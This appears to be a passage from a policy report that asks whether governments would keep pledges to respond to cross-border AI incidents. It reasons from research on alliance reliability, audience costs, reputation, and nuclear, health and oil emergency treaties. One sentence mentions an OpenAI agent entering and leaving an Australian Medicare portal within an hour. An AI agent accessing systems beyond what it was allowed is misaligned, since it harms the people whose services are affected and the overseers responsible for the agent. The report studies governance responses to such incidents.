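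Tomz and colleagues tested whether an alliance changes what voters want. In 2022 they asked more than 14,000 people in 13 NATO countries whether they would support defending Bosnia, Finland, Georgia or Sweden against a hypothetical Russian attack, and randomly varied whether the country was described as a NATO member. On average, 45 per cent supported defending a non-member and 74 per cent supported defending a member. Membership raised support by at least 23 percentage points in every country surveyed. The increase was larger for Bosnia and Georgia, which most respondents would not otherwise have wanted to defend, than for Finland and Sweden.

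In earlier experiments on Americans, Tomz and Weeks (2021, *Military Alliances and Public Support for War*) found that alliances made the most difference to public support for intervention when it was costly and the stakes were low. This is encouraging for an AI pledge because a home state is most tempted to default under those conditions (high C and low B). Tomz and Weeks attribute the effect partly to fear for the country's reputation.

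The effect may be weaker elsewhere. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf ran a similar experiment in six countries and summarise it in *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally* (Peace Research Center Prague). A formal alliance raised support for intervention most in Britain, followed by the United States, Russia and China, and least in India and Brazil.

A public pledge also has to convince the foreign government that relies on it, and the historical record casts some doubt on whether it does. According to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whose work Takei and colleagues cite, Khrushchev did not seriously consider American domestic politics during the Cuban missile crisis. Takei and colleagues reply that crises like this one may be a misleading sample. If a leader's audience costs are obviously high, the opponent may give way before a crisis begins, leaving historians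 no crisis to study.

In an October 2025 experiment, 1,404 Americans read about a foreign leader who wanted the United States to close a military base in a neighbouring country. Some read that the leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, while others read that the leader made no threat. Participants estimated whether the leader's own people would approve. Expected approval was 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat than after no threat. The drop was about the same for a democracy (27.1 points) as for a dictatorship (30.0), and threats from the two were about equally believable. If this carries over to promises of help, a public promise could commit an authoritarian government about as well as a democratic one. But the participants were ordinary citizens, and officials with intelligence reports may judge differently.

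Leaders have ways to avoid punishment for breaking a promise. *Manipulating Public Beliefs about Alliance Compliance* (Reiter and Greenhill, 2024) found that Americans became less supportive of sending troops when the president and opposition leaders agreed that the treaty did not legally require it. Vague wording lets leaders make that argument. A signatory of the Paris Declaration, for example, could do nothing after an incident and plausibly tell its voters that it had broken no promise. That claim would be much harder to make if it had pledged to suspend a model within 24 hours.

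Leaders can find excuses for breaking even a clear promise. *Is There a Trump Effect*, an experiment from the 2016 presidential transition, found that presidents could reduce audience costs by saying that backing down was in America's interest. Democrats accepted this justification from Donald Trump even though they doubted his credibility. A president who refused to suspend a leading American model could say that suspending it would put China ahead, and many voters might agree.

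Voters may be less likely to punish leaders for breaking a promise of restraint than for breaking a promise to act. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022), which repeated an earlier American experiment, confirmed that people punish leaders who back out of a military commitment. Unlike the original, it found no penalty for leaders who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it. If a victim state promised not to break into a partner's data centres to stop a runaway system and then did it anyway, its own voters might well forgive it.

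Above all, voters cannot punish a broken promise they never hear about. If a home state received a company's report and quietly failed to pass it on, the victim's government might not find out for months, and the home state's voters might never find out. Audience costs therefore add more credibility to a promise to shut down a system, when everyone can see whether it is still running, than to a promise to notify.

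### Does past conduct matter?

The other possible source of R is reputation abroad. Schelling argued that if the United States failed to respond to a Soviet probe in one place, more aggressive probes would follow elsewhere. On this view, the credibility of each commitment depends on whether a country keeps its others, so abandoning a partner in an AI incident would immediately make the country's military guarantees less credible.

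The political scientist Jonathan Mercer disagreed. He studied the crises before the First World War and those before and during the Korean War, and found that leaders did worry about their reputations, but often mistakenly (article quoted in Appel 2013, *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line*). Mercer's explanation is that when an adversary backs down, observers attribute this to the circumstances and do not conclude that the adversary is weak by nature.

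*The Credibility of Power* (Press, 2004) reached a similar conclusion from German decision-making in the 1930s. German leaders believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it had shifted towards Germany. Press found that they did not judge credibility by whether Britain and France had kept earlier commitments.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, think these critics looked for evidence in the wrong place. Governments use an opponent's past conduct to estimate how much it cares about an issue. By the time a crisis begins, they already count that estimate among the opponent's interests and may no longer mention where it came from. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister pointed to Suez and Rhodesia as evidence that Britain would not fight over former or remaining colonies.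 A historian who read only the records from after the invasion would find no direct evidence that Britain's reputation had mattered.

The study tested the argument on 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001. It counted a country as having a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and let the effect fade over ten years. It also allowed for differences in power, distance, political system and how often a country got into disputes.

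A country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded in ten years. Among countries other than the original opponent, which had only watched from outside, the increase was about 60 per cent. A change of leader did not erase the effect. Still, yielding had a smaller effect than many of the usual measures of power and interests.

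A pledge to help a partner depends more on a reputation for keeping promises than on a reputation for being willing to fight an enemy, and several studies find that a record of keeping promises matters. *The Costs of Reneging* (Gibler 2008) found that whether leaders had upheld their alliances when given the opportunity affected both their later alliances and their later disputes. *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (Crescenzi et al. 2012) used alliance histories from 1816 to 2000 and found that states with a reputation for upholding agreements were significantly more likely to join future alliances.

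Kimball and Alatassi doubted that the penalty for breaking an alliance was severe. They took 60 states whose alliances had ended before 1950 and checked which formed new ones afterwards. Of the 18 that had broken an alliance, 17 found new allies, compared with 31 of the 42 that had not. The test is rough because Gibler argued that violations make new alliances less likely during a leader's time in office, not that they prevent them for decades. Powerful states may also be both more willing to break promises to weaker partners and more attractive as allies.

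But the result does suggest that states forgive, and LeVeck and Narang (2017) help explain how. In *How International Reputation Matters*, they argue that states give less weight to a broken promise if the state that made it was in "harder times". That is a sensible way to judge character, but it weakens R when C is high. A home state that refused to shut down a model during a war or a financial crisis could expect some sympathy, even though the victim had counted on the shutdown.

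States also form larger alliances to protect themselves against partners they do not fully trust. Narang and LeVeck used 71 violations of two-party alliances between 1919 and 1989 to score each state's unreliability. Each past violation made a state's next alliance about 4 per cent more likely to have more than two members. In a larger group, one member's default does less damage. The unreliable members also tended to bring more military power, which may be why others accepted them.

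States could use only part of this strategy in an AI pledge. Extra partners could make up for one that failed to send engineers, but not for a home state that refused to order a shutdown.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. A reply to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in War on the Rocks accepts that a country's general record probably affects how allies and adversaries judge its promises, but rejects the simpler idea that every lapse damages its credibility. For AI, this would mean that one missed warning does little harm to a government's reputation, but habitually shielding its companies does a lot.

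### Reputation for a response nobody has yet had to make

No state has ever had to shut down a major AI system at a partner's request, so none has a record of doing it. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results suggest that a government's record as a military ally would count for something, but not much. In their data, a country that had recently backed down over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Backing down over other matters had a far smaller effect on territorial challenges, and that effect fell just short of statistical significance. Defending a border seems at least as different from restraining a software company as territorial disputes are from other disputes.

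Smaller AI incidents could build a more relevant record, though slowly. If partners think a home state's B + R is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12, they see a one in six chance that it would carry out a response costing 10. Suppose the state then handles a minor incident well, at a cost of 4. Its B + R must be at least 4, but the chance that it reaches 10 rises only to one in four. If the state had failed, the chance would have dropped to zero. Prompt warnings and shared logs would therefore give partners little evidence that a state would carry out a costly shutdown, but a failure to provide them would be a bad sign.

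This calculation assumes that B and R are the same for every incident. In a disaster, the home state's own citizens might also be in danger, which would raise B. A government that neglected a minor foreign incident might then act quickly in its own interest.

Partners could also watch how a government treats AI companies at home. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* argues that leaders can earn a reputation for resolve abroad through domestic decisions, and reports that one of President Reagan's domestic actions impressed Soviet officials. A government that had forced a leading developer to suspend a model to protect its own citizens would have shown that it had the legal power to do so and could bear the consequences, but not that it would do the same when only foreigners were at risk.

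## How often have states kept promises to defend one another?

Political scientists' estimates of the share of alliances that states honour in wartime range from 23 to 75 per cent. The estimates cover many of the same wars, but differ largely because researchers disagree about what a promise required and what counts as keeping it. Governments could easily have the same disagreements after an AI incident.

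### From one quarter to three quarters

To measure reliability, researchers search a list of wars for states that had an ally when the fighting started. They check whether the war met the treaty's trigger (the casus foederis) and then whether the ally did what it had promised.

The first studies of whether states kept their alliance promises did not check what each state had promised. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, describes two from the 1980s that measured only how often states joined their allies' wars. They found rates of 27 and 23 per cent. By this measure, a state that had promised only to consult its ally counted as unreliable if it stayed out of the war.

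Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, examined exactly which threats alliance treaties covered and what help they promised. They found that allies kept these promises 74.5 per cent of the time in wars before 1945.

Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, then asked which states were responsible for the remaining quarter. She argues that leaders rarely sign demanding agreements they expect to break, so defaults should occur when something has changed since the signing or when breaking the promise has mild consequences. In the data, states whose power or political institutions had changed since the signing were more likely to default, as were major powers and non-democracies, which she expected to suffer less for it.

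In 2018, Berkemeier and Fuhrmann applied much the same method to wars up to 2003 and found much lower rates. States had honoured 50 per cent of all commitments and 41 per cent of defence pacts, but 14 per cent of defence pacts from 1945 onwards. Storm's counts of the cases in each period imply that the rate for defence pacts before 1945 was about 61 per cent.

The newest estimate is more favourable. In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) used updated data and several alternative coding rules, and concluded that states honoured about two thirds of the alliances invoked by wars over two centuries. They also found that alliances were less reliable after the Second World War, particularly those with many members, but attributed this to a small number of closely related cases.

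| Study | Wars covered | Share honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two studies from the 1980s | Up to 1965 | 27% and 23% |
| Leeds and colleagues | Before 1945 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all commitments | 1816–2003 | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts | 1816–2003 | 41% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts | 1945–2003 | 14% |
| Chiba and colleagues | About 200 years | About two thirds |

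### What counts as keeping a promise

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann counted a state as having joined its ally's war only if it contributed at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 people in battle. If a state had promised defence and did less than this, they counted its promise as broken, so some of the violations after 1945 look odd on close inspection.

The dataset records the American commitment to Taiwan as violated in the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958. In August of that year, China began shelling Kinmen and Matsu, islands close to the Chinese coast that Taiwan's government held. The United States had promised in a 1954 treaty to "act to meet the common danger", without specifying how, how much or how soon. It sent Taiwan artillery and air-to-air missiles, escorted its supply boats and drew up plans that included nuclear strikes on the mainland. China declared a ceasefire on 6 October, and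 Taiwan kept the islands. An AI pledge could produce a similar dispute over whether it was kept if a home state handed over its developer's logs and sent engineers, but left the model running.

When an alliance has several members, one absence can evidently be enough to mark the whole alliance as broken, even if the others fought. Chiba and colleagues therefore produced separate estimates for alliances and for individual allies. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, for example, recorded the alliance of Australia, New Zealand and the United States as violated in the Korean War because their source did not list New Zealand as a participant. A later version of that source does list it, and Storm points out that this correction would change the violation to a kept promise.

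Some promises were impossible to keep in full. When El Salvador and Honduras went to war in 1969, the United States had a duty to defend both under the same two treaties, and the dataset records a violation of each.

Repeated failures by the same group also weigh heavily in a small sample. The Arab League appears seven times in the list of post-1945 cases that Storm reproduces, each time as a violation. Those seven cases are good evidence about the Arab League, but weaker evidence about whether a typical defence pact became unreliable after 1945.

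### Why strong alliances seldom appear in the data

Wars are a biased test of alliances because attackers choose whom to attack. A government will often decide not to attack a country if it expects that country's allies to fight. The political scientist Alastair Smith, among others, has argued that wars therefore tend to test alliances whose reliability was already in doubt.

A made-up example shows how large the bias could be. Suppose there are 100 alliances. In 80 of them, the allies would keep their promises 95 per cent of the time, and in the other 20 only 25 per cent of the time. Attackers can roughly tell which alliances are unreliable, so they challenge half of those and only 5 per cent of the reliable ones. That produces 14 wars, and allies can be expected to help in about six of them. A researcher who studied only the wars would estimate reliability at 45 per cent, but the average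 across all 100 alliances is 81 per cent.

The sample of alliances tested by war is small, especially after 1945. Storm calculates that war tested 53 per cent of the defence alliances active between 1816 and 1944, but only 19 per cent of those active between 1945 and 2003. By the same method, war tested five of the 19 American defence alliances in the later period. NATO is not one of the five, partly because the dataset covers only wars between states and so excludes the attacks of 11 September 2001. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann note that major powers are scarce in their data and suggest that nuclear weapons may have deterred attacks on them.

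The same bias may make democracies look more reliable than they are. Nieman and Gibler, writing for the blog Political Violence at a Glance, argue that democracies look like better allies mainly because they tend to be in peaceful regions, where their commitments are rarely tested. If this is right, states should be careful about trusting a pledge to respond to AI incidents just because the state making it is a democracy.

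None of this proves that untested alliances are reliable. An alliance may go untested because nobody wanted to attack its members, and sometimes there is no war because an ally deserted its partner so early that the partner gave in without a fight.

### What the texts required

The cases below come from treaties and declarations with very different wording. Most left each state much freedom to choose what help to give.

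| Text | What would trigger it | What the parties promised | Freedom left to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| France–Czechoslovakia treaty, 1925 | A German breach of the Locarno agreements, with an unprovoked resort to arms | Immediate aid and assistance | Little |
| Rio Treaty, 1947 | An armed attack on an American state | To help meet the attack | Two thirds of members can vote for binding measures, but none has to use force without its consent |
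| North Atlantic Treaty, Article 5, 1949 | An armed attack on a member in Europe or North America | To assist with such action as each "deems necessary" | Wide |
| Budapest Memorandum, 1994 | A question about the parties' commitments to Ukraine | To consult, and to seek help from the UN Security Council if Ukraine faced nuclear aggression | No duty to defend |
| EU Treaty, Article 42(7), in force since 2009 | Armed aggression on a member's territory | Aid "by all the means in their power" | Each state picks its means, and neutral states keep their policies |
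| EU solidarity clause, Article 222, in force since 2009 | A terrorist attack, or a natural or man-made disaster | To act jointly | Each state picks its means |

### Czechoslovakia, 1938

France's promise to Czechoslovakia was the strictest of these, and France abandoned it. In September 1938 Hitler was demanding the Sudetenland, the border region where most of Czechoslovakia's German speakers lived. France did not want to fight Germany without Britain, which had no treaty with Czechoslovakia and was looking for a settlement. On 19 September the two governments proposed that Czechoslovakia give up the mainly German districts. When it resisted, their envoys warned President Beneš early on 21 September that he could not expect their help if he refused. His government agreed that day. At the end of the month, Britain, France, Germany and Italy settled the terms at Munich without a Czechoslovak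 representative in the negotiations.

As a result, a second ally, the Soviet Union, dropped out. It had promised in 1935 to help Czechoslovakia, but only if France did so first.

Strictly speaking, France did not violate the 1925 treaty. Its duty depended on an armed attack, and Czechoslovakia surrendered the territory without being attacked. Because there was no war, the best-known desertion of an ally in the twentieth century is missing from a dataset built from wars. Because of this selection problem, the dataset leaves out some of the worst failures to keep a promise as well as some of the most successful promises.

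### The Falklands, 1982

On 2 April 1982, Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory it claimed. After Britain sent a fleet to retake them, Argentina invoked the Rio Treaty, under which an attack on one American state counts as an attack on all. The other members could reasonably doubt that the treaty applied, since Argentina had used force first.

The members' foreign ministers passed a resolution on 28 April by 17 votes to none, with four abstentions, including the United States. It supported Argentina's claim to the islands and called for an end to the fighting, but it imposed no measures on Britain. Two days later the United States announced sanctions on Argentina and offered Britain military supplies. A second resolution in late May condemned the British attack and invited members to give Argentina whatever help each considered appropriate. Peru supplied aircraft, but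 no member sent forces to fight.

In the 1982 Falklands War, the United States had a treaty with both Britain and Argentina but no legal duty to help either. It had no duty to Britain because the islands lie outside the area the North Atlantic Treaty covers. It backed Britain, the ally that mattered more to it. A home state could face a similar choice after an AI incident if it had a pledge with the victim but a closer partnership with the country running the system.

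### The United States, 2001

Article 5 dates from a time when Western Europe feared a Soviet attack and wanted American protection. NATO has used it only once, to help the United States. On 12 September 2001, a day after hijackers killed almost 3,000 people, NATO's members agreed that Article 5 would apply if the attack had come from abroad. On 2 October, after American officials briefed them on the evidence against al-Qaeda, they confirmed that it had. Storm notes that an armed attack on a member from abroad was enough, even though no state had carried it out. NATO has since accepted that a serious cyberattack could also qualify.

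The United States then asked its allies for eight measures, including shared intelligence, overflight rights, access to ports and airfields, and better protection for American facilities. The allies agreed to all eight on 4 October. NATO ships went to the eastern Mediterranean, and NATO radar aircraft patrolled American skies from 9 October until the following May, which freed American aircraft for use elsewhere.

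Every member gave real help, though it demanded fairly little of them at first. The United States planned and led the invasion of Afghanistan itself, with allies it selected, and NATO took command of the international force there only in 2003. The burden then grew, and more than 1,000 soldiers from allied and partner countries eventually died in Afghanistan. Article 5 did not require their governments to send them, but several leaders defended the deployments as a matter of solidarity with the United States.

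### France, 2015, and the clause nobody has used

After gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015, President Hollande invoked Article 42(7) of the EU Treaty, which no country had used before. He could have gone to NATO or used the EU's solidarity clause, which explicitly mentions terrorist attacks. But Article 42(7) gave the EU's institutions no formal role, so France could negotiate with each country directly.

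The other members' defence ministers backed the request unanimously on 17 November. On 4 December, Germany's parliament approved up to 1,200 troops, reconnaissance aircraft, a tanker plane and a frigate for the campaign against Islamic State. Belgium sent a frigate to escort the French aircraft carrier. Others offered soldiers for missions in Africa and Lebanon to relieve French forces. Britain extended its air strikes from Iraq to Syria, but its government had wanted to do this for some time, so it is hard to tell how much difference the treaty made. In practice, the promise to help by "all the means in their power" meant whatever each government was willing to offer.

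Article 222 is in some ways a better fit for AI. It covers man-made disasters, so a victim would not have to show that anyone had attacked it. But under 2014 EU rules, a government can invoke the clause only after it has tried the other national and European means available, and only if the crisis clearly overwhelms its own capabilities. No government has invoked it, because even during the Covid-19 pandemic they managed with those other means. The 2014 threshold would have excluded every AI incident of 2026 described above.

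### Ukraine, 2014 and 2022

The Budapest Memorandum includes a promise to consult, but most of its promises are about restraint. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it.

After Russia seized Crimea in early 2014, Ukraine asked for consultations. American, British and Ukrainian ministers met in Paris on 5 March. The Russian foreign minister was also in Paris but did not attend. In February 2022, President Zelensky said that Ukraine had tried three times since 2014 to convene the signatories of the Budapest Memorandum, without success. He announced a fourth attempt, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion five days later. The Security Council could not act because Russia has a veto.

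Britain and the United States nonetheless gave Ukraine far more than the memorandum required, including tens of billions of dollars' worth of weapons after 2022. They had their own reasons to want Russia to fail. In the previous section's terms, B was high enough for them to act with hardly any pledge, although they did not fight.

Wording therefore seems to have been a poor guide to how much help arrived. France gave no help despite its strict promise, every member responded under the loosely worded Article 5, and Ukraine received a great deal of help after being promised only talks. Five cases cannot settle the matter, especially since the governments faced very different risks. War with Germany in 1938 might have destroyed France, whereas lending radar aircraft to the United States endangered nobody. But the cases do suggest that a partner should consider how much a response would put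 at risk for the state promising it before relying much on the wording.

### American guarantees in 2025 and 2026

Trust in NATO's defence promises fell during the first year of President Trump's second term, though nobody tested them in that time. For *Retrenchment Signaling and the Erosion of NATO Credibility under Trump 2.0*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2026) repeated surveys over a year in the United States, Britain, Germany, Poland, Canada and Russia, and among members of the British and German parliaments. They found that the credibility of American commitments to NATO had fallen sharply. The credibility of the other allies rose, but by less, so NATO as a whole lost credibility. The researchers call this a "substitution deficit" and argue that alliances with one dominant member are prone to it.

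Other polls also show confidence falling. Smeltz, in *Transatlantic Publics Lose Confidence That Allies Will Help in Event of Attack*, collects several of them for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs. Between 2022 and spring 2026, the share of people who considered the United States a reliable partner fell from 83 to 39 per cent in Germany, from 82 to 49 per cent in Britain and from 85 to 57 per cent in Poland. It rose slightly in Hungary. In the 14 NATO countries that the European Council on Foreign Relations surveyed, majorities thought the United States would not defend them.

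Americans have also become doubtful. In 2025, 62 per cent were confident that European forces would help if someone attacked the United States, but by 2026, 47 per cent expected European allies to do so. An internal NATO poll put the figure at 43 per cent, according to Executive Digest's *Trump abala confiança dos americanos na NATO* (2026).

Smeltz links the decline to American demands that Denmark hand over Greenland, threats to annex Canada, and Trump's anger that European allies stayed out of the American and Israeli war in Iran. Those allies had not broken Article 5, which covers attacks on members, not wars that members start. But a government that feels let down may become less willing to help its allies, even if they kept to the treaty.

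The official text has hardly changed. In NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), issued on 8 July, all the leaders reaffirmed their "ironclad commitment" to Article 5. Trump's remarks have been less consistent. UnHerd reported that when journalists asked him about Article 5 in June 2025, he replied that "it depends on your definition" but affirmed the commitment soon afterwards. He dodged a direct question again after the Ankara summit, according to the Estonian think tank ICDS (2026). Zakharova (2026), for the Russian state outlet Vesti, reported another evasive answer on 2 December, but that report deserves some caution because Russian state media have an interest in making NATO look weak.

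Washington has also been reducing its contribution. Its defence strategy offers Europe "critical but more limited" support, and the German Marshall Fund's *Withdrawing Credibility* argues that recent decisions to withdraw forces do more harm to trust than to NATO's military strength. American officials present the nuclear guarantee as separate from these cuts and unaffected by them, but RUSI's *NATO 3.0* finds the separation rather artificial. Troops on the ground are a sunk cost and a sign of interest, so allies could reasonably treat their withdrawal as evidence about both the conventional and the nuclear commitment.

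In an August 2026 document, the Pentagon asked allies whether they had been "publicly supportive" of Trump's foreign policy, and hinted that their answers would affect where American forces stayed. In *This is How NATO Dies*, Daalder (2026), a former American ambassador to NATO, regards this as a demand for loyalty that could destroy the alliance. Even on a milder reading, the request makes American protection look conditional on something the treaty does not mention.

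Some of the damage may be temporary. Half of Americans told the Chicago Council that relations with Europe had suffered but would probably improve under a new administration, and only 12 per cent thought the damage was beyond repair. Majorities in most of the European countries surveyed were similarly hopeful. But Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a country's reputation for backing down survived a change of leader, which is a reason to be less optimistic.

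The substitution deficit is probably the most worrying result for an AI pledge. European allies can buy more weapons to replace some of what the United States withdraws, but they have no substitute for an American shutdown order.

### What carries over to AI incidents

A fair first guess is that states would keep a clearly worded pledge two thirds of the time when called on to act. Leeds's findings suggest a lower rate for the most demanding promises, because major powers and states whose circumstances have changed since signing are more likely to default. The United States and China, the most likely home states for the AI models involved, are both major powers, and conditions would change quickly after signing as more firms came to depend on the models.

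The selection effect applies to only some AI incidents. A hostile government planning to misuse an AI system can pick a victim with unreliable friends, much as an invader can, but malfunctions occur regardless of a state's alliances. Pledges to respond to malfunctions would therefore be tested whether or not anyone believed them. In the example of the 100 alliances, accidents that struck at random would reveal the true rate of 81 per cent. However, even a perfectly credible pledge would not deter a malfunction.

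Letting each state choose what help to give was tolerable in 2001 and 2015 because many governments could contribute, and the victim could combine their offers. It would be more damaging in a pledge that depended on one home state. That government could truthfully claim to have assisted by sending experts and a message of sympathy, even if it declined to order a shutdown.

Military allies have also been slow to act compared with how quickly an AI incident can unfold. In 2001, NATO took three weeks to confirm that Article 5 applied and four to get radar aircraft into the air, which was quick for an alliance. The Rio Treaty's members took 26 days to pass their first resolution on the Falklands. By contrast, OpenAI's agent entered and left the Australian Medicare portal in about an hour.

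A partner could also break its promise without appearing to. A country whose hospitals have been damaged by a foreign AI system may depend on the system's home state for defence, trade and access to AI. The home state could privately advise the country not to invoke the pledge, as France and Britain advised Czechoslovakia to give up its border regions, and the country might decide that it had no choice.

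## Have treaties on help in nuclear, health and oil emergencies held?

Treaties on nuclear accidents, epidemics and oil shortages resemble an AI pledge more closely than military alliances do, because the danger is often an accident or a natural hazard and may start on a partner's own soil. States have a mixed record of keeping these treaties. They have often reported late when a report would embarrass them or hurt their trade, and many have closed their borders despite official advice not to. They have been better at giving help, especially when they had built up stocks and trained staff beforehand.

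| Arrangement | Main promise | Run by | Freedom to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear notification convention, 1986 | To tell affected states about an accident at once | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | None, but the state itself first judges whether the accident matters to others |
| Nuclear assistance convention, 1986 | To answer a request for help promptly | IAEA | A state may decline to help |
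| International Health Regulations, 2005 | To report a possible emergency within 24 hours, and to keep border measures proportionate | World Health Organization (WHO) | States help "to the extent possible" |
| EU Civil Protection Mechanism, as of early 2020 | To consider requests for help | European Commission | Offers are voluntary |
| Oil agreement, 1974 | To hold stocks, and to share oil in a severe shortage | International Energy Agency (IEA) | Little, once sharing begins |

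### Chernobyl and the conventions of 1986

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1.23 am on 26 April 1986. Two days later, fallout on a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. Soviet officials at first told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident. Soviet television announced the accident at nine that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion, in a statement a few sentences long.

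Soviet officials habitually kept nuclear accidents secret, and Chernobyl's managers had played down the damage in their reports to Moscow. No general treaty required the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours. The delay in warning them mattered because iodine tablets protect the thyroid best when people take them before exposure or within hours of it. Poland detected the fallout with its own instruments and began handing out iodine on 29 April 1986, without waiting for data from Moscow. More than ten million children received it.

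Government experts drafted two conventions in about four weeks that summer, and the IAEA's members adopted both on 26 September. The experts could work quickly because the IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) finds that in other fields, too, governments respond best to a crisis when they can build on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. It recommends drafting AI agreements now so that governments can adopt them quickly after a crisis.

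The preamble of the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* says states should provide information "as early as possible" to limit harm across borders. After an accident, a state must tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, where and when, and then send data that would help them protect people. This duty covers accidents at private companies under the state's jurisdiction, as an AI pledge would have to. It applies only if the radioactive release could be significant for safety in another country, and the convention sets no numerical threshold for that. The duty doesn't cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report them voluntarily.

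The assistance convention requires less. Any party can ask any other for help, even if the accident happened in a third country. A state that receives a request must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse. A state that has had an accident can also refuse help, and it directs any foreign teams on its territory.

Both conventions let states opt out of binding dispute settlement, and the United States, the Soviet Union and China all did so for the notification convention. States can also opt out of the assistance convention's rules that protect foreign helpers from prosecution and damage claims. States making an AI pledge would need to decide whether to offer similar protections, since foreign engineers could crash a hospital's network while trying to repair it.

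The assistance convention had an early success. In September 1987 scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took apart an abandoned radiotherapy machine. The caesium inside contaminated about 250 people and killed four. Brazil asked for help, and foreign doctors and radiation specialists came with equipment, even though Brazil had signed but not yet ratified the convention. Helping required little from those who did it, and nobody had a reason to object.

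The notification convention failed in a harder case in 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, at levels too low to endanger Europeans. French analysts traced the cloud to the area between the Volga and the Urals, and later research pointed to Mayak, a Russian nuclear fuel plant. Russia denied that the plant was responsible, and no state has reported an accident as the source. Russia could also argue that the release was too weak to trigger the convention, even if the ruthenium was Russian. A home state could make the same argument about an AI incident if a pledge covered only "significant" harm and let that state decide what was significant.

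### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down over the next few days. Japan informed the IAEA on the first day, but foreign governments found the later information insufficient. The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, publicly asked for faster and more detailed reports and flew to Tokyo within a week. The United States advised its citizens to stay at least 80 kilometres from the plant, although Japan had ordered evacuation only within 20 kilometres.

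On 4 April the plant's operator began releasing about 10,000 tonnes of mildly radioactive water into the sea. South Korea complained that it had received no warning. In its report to the IAEA that June, Japan conceded that it had not given its neighbours satisfactory notice. Officials had been dealing with an emergency at home and seem to have given low priority to warning the neighbours.

Japan received many offers of help but struggled to use them. In its June report, the government admitted that no part of it was responsible for matching foreign offers to Japanese needs. American aircraft began mapping the fallout on 17 March, but the Japanese agencies that received the maps did not promptly publish them or pass them to the prime minister's office. Much of the most useful help came directly from the United States, which already had tens of thousands of troops in Japan under the two countries'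 alliance. A government with no AI specialists might similarly struggle to use a foreign developer's logs, even if they arrived quickly.

### Ebola and the health regulations

The International Health Regulations bind 196 states. Each state uses a decision chart to judge whether an event may be an international emergency, and if so, it must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports. If it asks a state to verify one, the state has 24 hours to give a first reply. The WHO's director-general decides whether to declare an international emergency and then recommends what other countries should do.

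Under the International Health Regulations, countries may impose stricter measures than the WHO recommends, but they need a scientific reason and may not restrict travel more than necessary. If their measures seriously disrupt travel, they must give the WHO their reasons within 48 hours. The regulations set no penalties for countries that break these rules.

The West African Ebola epidemic probably began with the death of a small child in Guinea in December 2013. Guinea reported it to the WHO in March 2014, soon after a laboratory in France had identified the virus. The three-month delay was mainly due to weak health services, not concealment. Local doctors had never seen Ebola and had no laboratory nearby that could test for it.

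The WHO then took another four and a half months to declare an emergency, on 8 August, by which time Ebola had killed more than 900 people. Internal documents that journalists later obtained show that WHO officials had worried about angering the affected countries and harming their economies. So the body that runs a treaty can also be slow, even when the state concerned has reported.

The WHO advised against general travel bans. Public health researchers Wendy Rhymer and Rick Speare later found that 58 of the 187 countries they could check had gone further than the WHO recommended. Australia and Canada, both rich countries with good hospitals, stopped issuing visas to people from the worst-hit states.

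Substantial help came in the autumn. The United States sent almost 3,000 troops to Liberia, Britain led the foreign response in Sierra Leone, and Cuba sent more than 200 doctors and nurses. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000 people. The regulations' vague clause on assistance required none of these deployments, and most came after the disease had begun to frighten people outside Africa, which raised B in the earlier inequality.

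### COVID-19

The WHO first learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the city health commission's website, not from a formal report by China. It asked China for verification on 1 January and got an answer on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline in the International Health Regulations. Chinese laboratories had decoded most or all of the virus's genome by then, but a team in Shanghai first made it public on 11 January, without official permission. China did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

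Local officials had reasons to play down the outbreak, including an important political meeting in the province that month. National authorities had told laboratories not to publish results without approval. Uncertainty about a new disease also caused part of the delay.

The WHO's expert committee was divided on 22 and 23 January, and the director-general declared an emergency on 30 January. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 thought he could have done so about a week earlier. It was more critical of the governments, most of which did little during February even though they had received the highest alert the regulations provide.

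Governments closed their borders, although the WHO had advised against restrictions on travel and trade. By 27 February, 38 countries had told the WHO about measures that significantly disrupted travel, and by late April every country had travel restrictions of some kind. Not all of this should be counted as bad faith, because the WHO's advice may have been wrong for some countries. New Zealand closed its border in March and kept deaths very low for two years.

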